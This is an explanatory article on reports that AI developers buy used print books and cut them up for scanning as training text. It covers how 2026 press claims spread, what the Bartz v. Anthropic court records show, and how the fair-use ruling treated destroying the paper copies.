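# AI companies' purchase and destruction of used print books for training text

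## What the July 2026 reports said

Some artificial intelligence companies buy used print books in bulk and scan them for text to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from vast amounts of writing to predict and produce text. The scanning method is called destructive scanning. Someone cuts off the book's spine so that the loose pages can go through a fast scanner, and the paper is then recycled or thrown away. Court records document the practice at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. 404 Media's August 2026 investigation, *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, reports that Amazon does the same at a warehouse in Las Vegas.

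The press in several countries covered the subject in the summer of 2026. LiFO's *Οι εταιρείες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης αγοράζουν παλιά βιβλία επειδή δεν περιέχουν κείμενα AI* appeared in Greece on 22 July, and GeekWeek's *Giganci AI kupują i niszczą stare książki. Trwa wielkie skanowanie* ("AI giants are buying and destroying old books") appeared in Poland on 27 July. Both said with little hedging that AI companies wanted old books because they contained no AI-generated text. Neither outlet was the first to report the story, and some of what they reported as fact had begun as a bookseller's guess or a supplier's sales pitch, some weeks earlier or only the day before.

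### How a model learns, and why 2022 matters

A model begins as a set of adjustable numbers, usually billions, that produce gibberish. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word book is roughly 120,000 tokens. Given a stretch of the text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gives the actual next token probability p, the error is −ln p, which is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. The software adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, then moves on through the text. After enough of this, the model has learned grammar, facts and ways of arguing, along with any mistakes and mannerisms in the text.

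It matters who wrote the text because a model that trains on another model's output learns to predict that model instead of human writers. Contamination here means AI-written text in material that is supposed to be human writing. (Researchers also use the word for test questions that leak into training text.) The fear is that contamination could lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy in models that train, generation after generation, on the output of earlier ones.

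Developers also deliberately train on AI-generated writing, called synthetic text. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Claude learns from public web data, datasets the company buys, and data it generates internally. A developer that pays for human text therefore doesn't necessarily consider AI text harmful, and may just want to know which text is human and which is AI-generated.

The usual dividing line is 2022 because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year. After that, anyone could produce fluent pages almost for free. Web pages don't reliably show who or what wrote them, but a printed book normally has its year of publication inside. The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books* reports the sales argument that books from before 2022 cannot contain chatbot text because they are older than the chatbots. The cutoff is slightly off in both directions. Customers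 could already generate passable prose with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and most books that reached shops during 2022 were finished before ChatGPT existed. Still, publication year is a convenient test for software that has to sort a million titles.

### Used books and rare books

The booksellers' terms probably caused more confusion in the coverage than the technical ones. A used book is any second-hand copy, usually cheap and one of many. An out-of-print book is one that no publisher still sells new, though plenty are cheap and easy to find. Antiquarian and rare books are copies that collectors value for age, scarcity or condition, and the trade has no agreed threshold for either term. An ISBN is the number that has identified most trade editions since about 1970, and a buyer with a list of ISBNs can have software place the orders without anyone looking at the books.

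Translation made the reports less accurate. A German *Antiquariat* or a Polish *antykwariat* can sell anything from medieval manuscripts to old cookbooks and paperbacks. On 8 July, Codreanu retold the German story for English readers in *AI Developers Buy Old Books in Germany to Train Language Models* and called the shops "rare-book and antique-book stores".

### What LiFO and GeekWeek reported

LiFO's headline translates as "AI companies are buying old books because they do not contain AI texts". The standfirst describes old print as an escape from AI's own junk and texts from before 2022 as "clean". It says only that some of the books lose their spines as they are turned into data. The headline doesn't name a company, but LiFO tagged the piece with Anthropic's name. Neither the headline nor the standfirst gives a number of books.

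GeekWeek went much further. Its writer, Krzysztof Sulikowski, identified the buyers as technology companies and intermediaries acting for them. He reported that dealers in Germany, Switzerland and Austria were seeing an unprecedented wave of bulk orders. The buyers wanted non-fiction from the 1970s onward: scholarly works, law, linguistics, economics and regional history. They usually took exactly one copy of a title, typically one that had sat unsold for years. Sulikowski gave totals of about 700,000 volumes in Germany and 3 million worldwide, and wrote that the 3 million had already disappeared from the market. Guillotines cut off the spines, and scanners read 80 to 120 pages a minute. According to the article, an American court had accepted the practice as fair use, the US rule that permits some copying of protected works without permission, but its legality in the European Union was unclear.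 The article's opening summary ended with worries about the privatisation of cultural heritage, censorship and the loss of collective memory.

GeekWeek ran together two reasons for buying the books. It said that developers have used up the text on the internet and need knowledge that was never online, and that they are turning to books from the analogue era because AI output has contaminated what is online. These reasons would lead to different purchases. A developer that needed new text would skip any book it could already get as a scan. One that was worried about AI writing would be content with a scan made in 2010, and would have no reason to prefer a book from 1975 to one from 1925.

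### Where the claims came from

LiFO's Greek story very likely derives, directly or through a retelling, from 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books Because They're Free of AI Slop*. The American technology site published its story on 21 July, and Slashdot readers were arguing about it that afternoon on *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* (2026), a discussion page that quotes it at length. LiFO's story went online at 11:11 the next morning. Its headline matches 404 Media's except that it omits "tons" and replaces "slop" with "texts". The next line of the Greek story uses *savoura*, or junk, for "slop".

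The American story is more cautious than its headline. Emanuel Maiberg, who wrote it, found the sales pages of ISBNdb, a book-database firm that offered to source print books for AI developers. Maiberg also spoke to an anonymous bookseller whose sales had jumped since April. In the extracts in skybrian-links' *AI companies are buying tons of old books*, Maiberg cautions that it is hard to state as fact that the books go into training, because ISBNdb and the online marketplaces hide buyers' names. Maiberg had also seen no evidence that ISBNdb or any AI company was behind this bookseller's sales. The reason given in the headline came from ISBNdb's argument for why developers should buy old books, which is weak evidence of why any developer does.

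Retellings almost immediately dropped the distinction between what the supplier offered and what customers ordered. Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, credited 404 Media on 22 July, but according to the summary line, firms "buy 1,000 to 1 million pre-2022 books at a time". A million was the largest order the supplier offered to fill, and nobody had shown that a customer had ordered that many.

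GeekWeek's material is mostly older and comes from the German-speaking countries. On 11 June, Tischer's *Kaufen KI-Unternehmen deutsche Antiquariate leer?* (2026) asked whether AI companies were buying up the stock of German second-hand bookshops. On 22 June, *Jagd auf alte Bücher* ("The hunt for old books"), from the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, gave both of the Polish figures as one unnamed dealer's estimate. It also reported the preference for non-fiction after 1970, the single copy per title and most of the list of subjects. Codreanu's article, which relays reporting by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, has nearly the same list and cites SRF for part of its account, so Deutsche Welle may well be the link between the Swiss report and the Polish one. Another Polish site, Benchmark.pl, openly credited Deutsche Welle on 29 July in *Giganci "pożerają" stare książki. Unikaty znikają bezpowrotnie*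 (2026).

GeekWeek presented the figures with more certainty than SRF had. SRF wrote that the dealer "estimates the presumed volume" at 700,000 titles in Germany and three million worldwide. GeekWeek left out the dealer, wrote "it is estimated" instead, and changed the titles to volumes that someone has bought and taken off the market. The number of titles and the number of volumes are about the same if a single buyer takes one copy of each title, but not if several buyers are at work. SRF's report does not give the scanning speed, so Sulikowski had at least one other source.

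The Swiss report doesn't mention contamination either. SRF attributes the demand to the exhaustion of freely available web text, the language and style of old specialist books, and a possible legal advantage in owning the paper copy. GeekWeek must have got the idea of text unspoiled by AI from somewhere else, perhaps from the previous week's American coverage or from German booksellers. Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news outlet, reports that a Berlin bookseller called old books "pure" texts. So a supplier and a bookseller could both offer this explanation, but neither was buying books to train a model.

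Over the next two weeks, reports began to describe the books as rare. The dealer SRF interviewed had insisted that the orders were for the opposite, dusty stock that nobody had wanted for years. By 1 August, the page for *Millions of books face destruction as AI companies race for training data* (Udinmwen, 2026) had an alternative headline that mentioned "ultra-rare books" and a description that mentioned centuries-old volumes that survived wars. *AI companies are destroying rare books* (Newkey-Burden, 2026) followed on 7 August. Centuries-old volumes have no ISBN, so they cannot be among the purchases that the Swiss report describes. Scarce books from after 1970 may have ISBNs, and the anonymous American bookseller believed that some of those books had gone.

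A few reports treated AI companies' involvement as uncertain. Hubacher (2026) wrote in *Rätsel um plötzliche Bücher-Bestellungen bei Antiquariaten* on 26 June that AI training "could" be behind the orders. In mid-August, n-tv's *Kaufen KI-Firmen massenhaft gebrauchte Bücher* (2026) still treated the claim as an accusation for its journalists to check.

### The claims to test

The July reports tell one continuous story, but it contains at least six claims, and some could be true while others are false.

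1. AI companies are the buyers. What dealers in Germany and Switzerland could see was a Canadian company, Zoom Books, which denies the accusations. Who, if anyone, stood behind it was their inference.

2. They buy whole stocks. This comes from headlines about shops "bought empty", including SRF's. GeekWeek wrote of whole pallets, which is a way of shipping books and a much smaller claim. Tischer reported orders of up to 1,000 copies per dealer. A dealer with 30,000 titles who sells 1,000 of them has filled a pallet or two and still has 29,000.

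3. They want text free of AI writing. The cut-off around 1970 does little to support this, because a book from 1925 is just as free of it. Roger Sonnewald, a bookseller in Tübingen whom Codreanu cites, offered another reason: libraries have already digitised most of the earlier German literature. Ordering by ISBN would produce the same cut-off with no thought about content at all.

4. Internet text is running out. This is a claim about quantity, and it could hold even if nobody had ever published a line of AI writing.

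5. The buyers destroy the books. For Anthropic's earlier programme the court papers settle it. For the 2026 orders somebody has to find out where the parcels went.

6. Heritage is lost. Pulping one copy of a common textbook takes nothing from the record if libraries hold others. The claim needs evidence about how many copies survive, title by title, and a total of 3 million says nothing about that.

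### Timeline

- Early 2024: Anthropic starts Project Panama, its programme of buying and destructively scanning books.
- August 2024: Three authors sue Anthropic for copyright infringement. Goldin (2026), in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This*, quotes the internal papers that the case later brought out.
- June 2025: A federal judge, William Alsup, rules that Anthropic's scanning of the books it had bought was fair use.
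- January 2026: The Washington Post describes Project Panama from unsealed court papers, and book sites such as Literary Hub spread the details.
- Late April 2026: Orders from a Canadian company begin to reach German dealers, according to Tischer.
- 11 to 26 June 2026: German and Swiss outlets report the orders.
- 21 July 2026: 404 Media publishes its story on ISBNdb. LiFO follows on 22 July and GeekWeek on 27 July.
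- 30 July 2026: ISBNdb withdraws its offer to AI developers and, as 404 Media reports, calls it "a test of market interest".
- 31 July 2026: Fortune carries Anthropic's statement that none of its programmes acquires or destroys rare or antiquarian books.
- Early August 2026: Booksellers in Australia describe the same kind of orders, many of them from Zoom Books, as The Next Web reports.
- 17 August 2026: The tracked book turns up at Amazon's site in Las Vegas, in a story that Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, links to the same day.
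- 8 September 2026: Bilanz's *Alte Bücher werden in kleine Stücke zerlegt und für KI-Training genutzt* (2026) brings a Wall Street Journal article to Swiss readers. Sellers in it are pleased with the jump in revenue and uneasy that irreplaceable books may be going to the guillotine.

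## What court records show about Anthropic's book scanning

The best evidence about the purchases comes from a lawsuit that three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, filed against Anthropic in August 2024. They obtained the company's emails, plans and meeting notes, and their lawyers questioned its staff under oath. Many of these documents are messages between colleagues who did not expect booksellers or reporters to read them, so they are better evidence of motives than a press statement would be.

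Details of the book scanning became public in two stages. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the book-buying in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). On 15 January 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, ruled on both sides' secrecy requests passage by passage in the same court's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026). She refused many of them and gave the lawyers six days to file less redacted versions. The Washington Post reviewed more than 4,000 pages and published its account later that month. A library-news post titled *Washington Post* after the newspaper (Price, 2026) quotes the article at length.

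### The pirated books

Before it bought any books, Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated copies. In January or February 2021, around the time the company was founded, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate library Library Genesis (LibGen). The download ran for 11 days, according to Slashdot's *How Anthropic Built Claude* (2026), which summarises the Post's article. In July 2022 Anthropic's engineers compared the seven million files in another collection, the Pirate Library Mirror, with what they already had and took only the two million or so that were missing, as Alsup recounted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). Anthropic could have bought books from many places at the time, but its chief executive,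 Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog".

Anthropic finished the last of these downloads four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so by the end of 2022 it already held about seven million book files containing almost no chatbot-written text. Because it never deleted them, it had little reason to buy print books just to avoid AI-generated text.

Anthropic had no legal right to the pirated book files. Staff became "not so gung ho about" training on them "for legal reasons". Once the company stopped using them, Alsup wrote, its models suffered a "performance hit", and it looked for books that would match "old-books quality". The "old books" were the pirated files, whatever year the books were published, though readers who know the headlines of July 2026 will probably misread the phrase.

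### The switch to print

Amodei and Anthropic's head of training discussed the "cost to buy all the books in" LibGen, a pirate library, and how likely they were to find any given title for sale. LibGen thus served roughly as a list of books to buy. The company's buyers then filled a database with details of books they wanted but did not yet have.

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's project to scan university library collections. His job was to get "all the books in the world" while avoiding as much as possible of the slog Amodei had described. That spring Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licensing their books for training, but he "let those conversations wither". Judge Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued, because another large technology company soon signed a licence with a major publisher.

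Anthropic (2025) gave a different explanation in its motion for summary judgment. It argued that licensing was not a practical way to assemble even the book portion of its training text, and that no market could develop for so many works. Both explanations have some merit. A few large publishers could have licensed their lists, as the other company's deal suggests. But nobody could have negotiated for every book in the world, because the copyright owners of many out-of-print titles are hard to trace. Buying second-hand copies avoids this problem because the buyer only has to deal with the seller.

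The team first considered libraries and bookshops as sources. According to notes from a March 2024 meeting, the Strand, a large New York bookshop, was "interested in providing used books", and staff also discussed approaching the New York Public Library or "a new library that is chronically underfunded". It is unclear whether Anthropic pursued the library idea. The Strand told the Post that it sold Anthropic nothing, although some retellings, including Literary Hub's, name it as a source.

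The Post identified two suppliers, Better World Books and the British company World of Books, both very large second-hand retailers. Anthropic often bought books in batches of tens of thousands. One exhibit in the case is titled "BWB Remaining Currently Available Consumer Inventory". BWB is presumably Better World Books, so somebody seems to have been working from a list of what that seller still had in stock. Another exhibit is an email to Oceano, a Mexican bookseller, which suggests that the search went beyond books in English.

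Anthropic meant to buy each title only once. It had found that repeating text in the training data makes a model memorise that text and perform less well overall. Software could catch most duplicates before purchase by comparing ISBNs, which staff also used to work out a book's edition and language.

### From a bound book to training text

Outside contractors did the cutting and scanning. The exhibit list names one firm, Datamation, in the title of a "Book Scanning Proposal". Put together from the court's orders and the proposal text that Literary Hub relays, the process went roughly like this:

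1. Workers put the book into a "hydraulic powered cutting machine", which takes off the spine, and trim the loose sheets to a workable size.
2. They feed the sheets through "high speed, high quality, production level scanners". For softcovers they scan the front and back covers too.
3. Text-recognition software identifies the letters in each page image. The result is a PDF that holds pictures of the pages together with text that a computer can search and copy.
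4. A recycling company collects the paper.
5. Anthropic adds the book to its own catalogue and stores the file in what staff called the "research library".
6. When engineers prepare to train a model, they choose a set of books from the library and copy it. Software removes headers, footers and page numbers, drops repeated books, and splits what remains into tokens.

Cutting off a book's spine saves labour because nobody has to turn the pages during scanning. Training does not require discarding the paper, but doing so helped Anthropic in court because Judge Alsup treated each digital file as a replacement for the print copy it came from.

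Anthropic staff planned to "store everything forever" and saw "no compelling reason to delete a book", even one they would never train on. Notes from the data team's monthly meetings with the finance department discuss accounting for the books as a capital asset, as another company would for machinery.

Alsup found that Anthropic had trained two models on different subsets of the scanned books, and that each subset was only a fraction of the whole. Engineers tried more books, fewer books and different books to see what helped. Anthropic may have cut up and scanned some books that it had not used to train any model by the time of the ruling.

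### How many books, how fast and at what price

Alsup wrote that Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on "millions" of print books. Both figures are vague because, in many of the passages about quantities, Martínez-Olguín let the company hide the numerals but made it reveal the units. A reader may therefore learn that a number was in the millions, but not the exact number, so estimates differ. *Anthropic Possibly Purchased 1 Million Print Books for Scanning and AI Model Training*, by Friedman, gives a figure at the low end, which is hard to reconcile with Alsup's "millions."

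The most specific public figure comes from the proposal for scanning contractors, which called for converting 500,000 to two million books over six months. Because this was a plan, it does not show how many books the contractors finished, and Anthropic bought books for longer than six months.

The passages quoted from the papers don't give a scanning speed, but GeekWeek's figure of 80 to 120 pages a minute is plausible for this kind of work. At 100 pages a minute, a 300-page book takes three minutes. A dozen scanners running two shifts every weekday could finish half a million books in six months, and two million books would take about fifty scanners in the same time. That is a big order for a document-scanning business, but it needs no unusual equipment, and any other developer with the money could place a similar order.

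The best figure for spending comes from Anthropic's own lawyers, who told the court in June 2025 that the collection of scanned books had cost tens of millions of dollars. They were resisting a demand to hand the books over, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz v. Anthropic parties fight over production of datasets spreadsheet and books* (2025). If the company bought two million books and spent between $20 million and $90 million, each book cost $10 to $45, including cutting and scanning. If it bought more, the cost per book would be lower. The settlement over the pirated downloads came to about $3,000 a work, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), an announcement from Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms.

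The lawyers also told the court that the scanned collection was "available to no other AI company in the world". If Anthropic doesn't share its scans, a competitor that wants to obtain the same texts the same way has to buy and cut up another set of copies.

Whatever the exact total, it fell far short of Anthropic's goal. *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that the company's planners estimated that there were about 130 million unique books in the world. Two million would be about 1.5 percent of that.

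### Why Anthropic wanted books

The most common reason given for using books was the quality of their writing. In January 2023 a co-founder suggested that books could teach a model "how to write well", whereas the web would teach it "low quality internet speak". beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan to scan and dispose of millions of books*, a blog post with another extract from the Post's article, quotes both phrases. Another internal paper included a request for "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". An employee said that books were better than web content, and the authors' lawyers cited findings that fiction improved a model's prose and that books on mathematics and science improved its coding.

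Alsup concluded that Anthropic had come to see books as the cheapest way to build a first-rate model. He wrote that the company could have managed without them by paying staff writers to produce good examples, paying engineers to improve bad ones, or buying more electricity for longer training.

Anthropic also wanted breadth. Friedman quotes a company document in which "having every book" ranks above having a smaller number of acclaimed literary works. The company made an exception for self-published books, which it considered "lower quality". This preference for breadth would explain why a buyer might want an unsold textbook on regional law, the sort of book the Swiss dealer described. Under this policy, a buyer only has to check whether the library already has a title, without judging whether it is worth having.

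None of the documents quoted so far gives avoiding AI-written text as a reason, including Alsup's account of the purchases, Martínez-Olguín's passage-by-passage review of what Anthropic wanted to hide, and the extracts of the Post's reporting. The closest is the co-founder's remark about internet speak, written about two months after ChatGPT came out, when nearly all the bad prose on the web was still written by people. The policy on self-published books would now exclude many AI-written ones, but the recorded reason for it is quality.

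Anthropic's choice of books also counts against the idea. Alsup listed nine books by the three authors in the scanned library. The pirate collections lacked the three newest, from 2021, 2022 and 2023. The last of these, Bartz's novel *The Spare Room*, went on sale in June 2023, more than six months after ChatGPT's release. Nine books are a tiny sample, and there is no reason to think Bartz used a chatbot. But a buyer who insisted on books from before 2022, as the supplier's later sales pitch recommended, would have excluded the last two.

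No quoted passage from the released papers mentions avoiding AI-generated text as a reason for the programme, but the papers run to thousands of pages, and an unquoted page might. Anthropic could have known of the concern, since researchers were already warning about model collapse in 2023. Still, the documents repeatedly mention good writing, cost and legal risk, and those reasons are enough to explain the programme as it stood in 2024. Anthropic may have gained another reason since then that the papers would not show.

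The court record does not fully establish that Anthropic switched from pirating books to buying and scanning them for legal reasons. In August 2025, while refusing to put the case on hold, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) complained of "self-serving and sanitized declarations" from Anthropic and held that the company's reasons for the switch deserved "to be explained in the record". A trial might have produced that explanation, but the two sides settled the same month.

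### Secrecy and doubts inside the company

An internal planning document describes Project Panama, the book-buying programme, as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world" and adds, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." The court's exhibit list also includes an email labelled "re PR Risk". The company stayed quiet publicly until the lawsuit forced disclosure. As Friedman points out, Ars Technica, a technology news site, noticed the destruction of the books in Alsup's order in June 2025, seven months before the Post could report the project's name and plan.

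Anthropic's lawyers kept trying to keep the details private. Martínez-Olguín mostly agreed to let them withhold ordinary business information, such as prices and volumes, but she was scathing about the rest of their requests. She thought several redactions in one set of research notes served only to obscure how strong the authors' arguments were. Anthropic had already been allowed to narrow its request on another document, and she wrote that the company had been given two chances and "blew them both".

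There is less evidence about employees' doubts. According to Literary Hub, the Post found that the plan worried some employees, who saw that tearing up books to train a model would fit what critics already said about AI companies. That account is second-hand and gives no names or numbers. It describes concern about how the work would look and offers little evidence of concern for the books themselves.

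The wish for secrecy is relevant to the 2026 orders because a company that wants to stay unnoticed has an obvious reason to buy through an intermediary. In 2024, however, Turvey's team wrote to distributors and retailers directly, and no quoted passage from the court papers shows Anthropic using an intermediary to hide its identity.

### Other companies and later orders

Court records show that one company, Anthropic, cut up books it had purchased. Filings in other copyright cases show that Meta, Google and OpenAI were also eager for books, and in 2024 someone at Meta described access to a digital collection as "essential" to keeping up with rivals. But a company's eagerness for books, especially digital ones, is weak evidence that it bought printed copies, let alone destroyed them.

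The record is also of almost no use for identifying the destroyed titles. Apart from the authors' own nine books, the court's orders do not list what was scanned, although Martínez-Olguín unsealed some of the broad categories the buyers discussed, including textbooks, religion and consumer non-fiction. Sataua's *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam or phishing'* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it leaves rare and antiquarian books alone. This is believable for most of the stock, since the main suppliers were mass-market resellers that deal largely in common books, but checking it would require the catalogue that Anthropic compiled during scanning.

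It is harder to judge whether the German and Swiss orders belong to the same programme. As in those orders, Anthropic bought one copy per title, identified books by ISBN, took ordinary used stock and looked abroad. But any developer building a large library would do much the same, and so would a reseller filling gaps in its stock. The order sizes also differ, since Anthropic bought tens of thousands of books at a time from the biggest resellers, while the German dealers reported orders of up to 1,000 copies each.

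Anthropic seems to have intended to keep buying books. One exhibit is titled "Data Acquisition Opportunity 2025", and an expert witness for the authors discussed a range of sums that the company might still invest in books. If it had already bought all the titles it lacked from the large resellers, small specialist dealers would be the natural next source, though this is a guess. The two sides argued over fair use and class certification in the first half of 2025, so the exhibits they used predate the orders that reached German dealers in late April 2026.

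## Why destroying the paper copy mattered in court

Destroying a book one owns does not infringe copyright. Under the first-sale rule in Section 109 of the US Copyright Act, the owner of a lawful copy may sell it, lend it or throw it away. But the rule does not allow the owner to make another copy, and scanning makes one. So in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors, Anthropic had to justify the scanning. Destroying the paper copies mattered because Judge Alsup accepted it as part of that justification.

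### Training, scanning and piracy

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single purpose, training models, and that if training was fair then so was every step leading to it. The authors replied that building a permanent library was a separate use. Alsup agreed with the authors on this point in his order of 23 June 2025 for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He judged the training, the scanning of purchased books and the keeping of pirated books separately.

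US judges weigh four factors in deciding whether a use is fair: its purpose and character, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means that the copier does something new with the work instead of supplying a substitute for it.

Alsup found the training "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He compared a model to a reader who learns to write from other people's books. The authors feared a flood of competing works, and he answered that they might as well complain about schools teaching children to write well. He assumed in their favour that the models had memorised their books. But the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy, and Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if they had.

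The pirated library was not fair use, and all four factors counted against it. Anthropic could have bought the books, and it kept the files even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup ordered a trial on damages. He wrote that buying a copy later would not excuse the theft, though it might affect how much the company owed.

Alsup also found that scanning the millions of books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but for narrower reasons than the company had offered.

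### The replacement argument

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic paid for each print copy, so it was entitled to keep that copy in its library for good. The authors did not dispute this.
2. Scanning changed only the format. Storage space and searchability are not part of what an author creates, and the scanner neither added nor removed any content.
3. The digital file took the place of the paper, which the contractors discarded. Anthropic had one library copy before the scan and one after it.
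4. The file stayed inside the company. The authors had no evidence that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold a scan to anyone else.
5. Anthropic therefore took nothing that the Copyright Act reserves to authors, and the file should have the same legal standing as the paper book would have had on the library's shelf.

The authors also objected that the scanning kept them from charging more for a digital copy than for a used paperback. Alsup assumed that they could have charged more if the law had barred the scanning, but he held that copyright gives no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. Finally, the authors pointed out that files leak more easily than paper, but he saw no sign that Anthropic meant to distribute its files or could not protect them. He found that the purpose of the scanning strongly favoured Anthropic and that the amount copied also favoured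 it, since a library needs whole books. He treated the market effect as neutral and counted the nature of the works slightly against the company.

Alsup relied on three older cases. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, the oil company lost after its scientists photocopied journal articles for their own use. But Judge Pierre Leval remarked in 1992 that copying an article onto microfilm to save space "might" have been a persuasive transformative use. Leval also wrote the 2015 appeal ruling in Authors Guild v. Google, which held that Google could scan library books to let people search them. In the Sony Betamax case of 1984, the Supreme Court allowed viewers to record television programmes to watch later. Alsup observed that the number of copies rose by at least one in all of these cases. Anthropic's copying left the number unchanged, so he thought its use was "even more clearly transformative".

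The comparison is weaker than it looks. The Texaco passage is an aside about something Texaco had not done. Google won because its scans powered a search tool. The libraries got their books back, so that case did not involve one copy replacing another. The Copyright Act gives authors control over reproduction and contains no exception for people who discard the original afterwards. Alsup acknowledged that he was dealing with an "unusual situation".

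The argument that the scan simply replaced the paper copy also covers only the file in the library. Training required so many further copies of that file that the company said it could not practically estimate the number. Those copies were lawful because Alsup had found training to be fair use, not because the paper was destroyed. A developer that buys and scans books therefore needs both parts of the ruling, since the replacement argument alone would let it keep a searchable library but not train on it.

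### Did the law require destruction?

Many accounts of the case imply that destroying the paper copies mattered. beSpacific's *Anthropic destroyed millions of print books to build its AI models*, a repost of a 2025 news report, says the scanning qualified as fair use "only because" Anthropic had bought the books, destroyed the paper copies and kept the files to itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025) calls the destructive scanning of lawfully bought books "a key consideration". But the US Copyright Office's official summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, explains the result by the saved space, the searchability and the fact that Anthropic did not distribute the files, and doesn't list destruction among the reasons.

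Both readings have some support in the order. When discussing the purpose of the scanning, Alsup says that converting a book to save space and make it searchable was transformative "for that reason alone". In the final balance, he finds the use fair "as the purchased print copy was destroyed and its digital replacement not redistributed". The two passages can be reconciled, because a company saves shelf space only if it gets rid of the paper. But he didn't have to decide a case in which the company kept the paper copies, and he never tells a company to destroy a book. Destruction clearly helped Anthropic, but the order leaves open whether it was necessary.

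Anthropic began cutting up books more than a year before the ruling, so the ruling did not cause it to choose this method. The company's lawyers may have foreseen the argument, but cutting was the cheap way to scan in any case.

Destroying the original is not enough on its own either. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, denies in its August 2026 article *AI Developers’ Trail of Book Destruction* that there is any "destroy the original copy" loophole. It cites Capitol Records v. ReDigi, which involved a market for second-hand music files. ReDigi lost even though its software removed the seller's file as it made the buyer's, keeping the number of copies the same. The article also cites Napster, MP3.com and VidAngel, where judges rejected the argument that copying into a more convenient format is fair. But all of these businesses served outside customers, while Anthropic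 kept its scans to itself. The cases show that replacing one copy with another doesn't make copying lawful, but they don't settle whether it helps a company that doesn't share its copies.

So what would have changed if Anthropic had spared the books?

If Anthropic had scanned the books without cutting their bindings and stored them in a warehouse, it would have had two copies after paying for one, and it could not have claimed to be saving space. The scans would still have been searchable, and no file would have left the company. The difference to the author is hard to see, since readers have no access to a book in a locked warehouse or to a pulped one. The Internet Archive kept its paper copies after scanning them and lost to the publisher Hachette, but it was lending the scans to the public. A developer that kept both the books and the files private would have a reasonable case, though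 it would need a different argument from the one Alsup accepted.

Reselling the books would be harder to defend. Five developers could each scan the same copy and sell it to the next, making five digital copies from one book. If each had to destroy the copy it scanned, they would need five. The extra purchases wouldn't pay authors directly, because authors earn nothing from second-hand sales. But a resold copy goes back on the market, where somebody may buy it instead of a new one.

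Giving the books to a library raises the same problem, because the developer keeps a file while someone else has the book. But it is the closest option to the Google case, in which the original books went back to library shelves and the scanning was still fair. Copyright Alliance argues that judges should weigh the public interest, and that destroying rare books runs against the purpose of copyright. Alsup did not need to consider this, because the authors complained only about the change of format. A court might well be sympathetic to a developer that donated its books, but the developer would have to defend its scans by what it used them for, as Google did.

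Another fair use argument may hardly depend on what happens to the paper copies. Alsup discussed Sega v. Accolade, a 1992 case in which a software company bought game cartridges and copied their code solely to learn how to make compatible games. The copying was a necessary step towards a fair use, and the decision did not depend on destroying the cartridges. A developer that scanned books only for training, and kept no general library "forever", could argue that its scans were also a necessary step towards a fair use. Anthropic made a similar argument, which failed because it had kept books for any use that might come up. No court has yet considered the argument from a developer that scanned books only for training.

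Works published before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States, so anyone may scan them and keep, lend or sell the paper copies. A developer gains nothing under copyright law by pulping a nineteenth-century book, and does so for speed or through carelessness.

### How far the ruling reaches

Alsup's order does not bind any other judge, even in the same courthouse. It also leaves part of Anthropic's conduct undecided. Hundreds of engineers could access the library and make copies for purposes other than training, and Alsup declined to approve those copies because the company had not disclosed enough about them.

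The case will probably never produce an appeal ruling on the scanning, because Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion. Judge Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). Claims had come in for about 91 percent of the more than 482,000 works covered (Associated Press, *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude*, 2026). The settlement covers far fewer works than the seven million pirated files, partly because the collections held many duplicates, including five copies of one of Bartz's novels. The lawyers receive over $101 million (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). Several appeals against the settlement followed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

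The settlement pays for downloads from two pirate collections, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, but not for the scanning of purchased books. The authors had proposed a second group of claimants for books that Anthropic bought, scanned and trained on, but Alsup's fair-use findings left that group with little to claim. An author whose book Anthropic bought second-hand and cut up gets a payment only if the settlement also covers a pirated copy of that title.

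A pirated book cost Anthropic about $3,000 in the settlement, while a bought and scanned one probably cost it less than $50, which gives other developers a reason to buy. The ruling plausibly set off some of the 2026 orders, and the Irish copyright lecturer Hyland (2026), in *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine*, suggests that it may be the real reason for the boom. Copyright Alliance blames the ruling for many developers' purchases of "billions" of books, far more than dealers have estimated. The timing is compatible with Hyland's suggestion, since the orders reached German dealers ten months after the ruling, but nobody has produced a document in which a buyer gives this reason.

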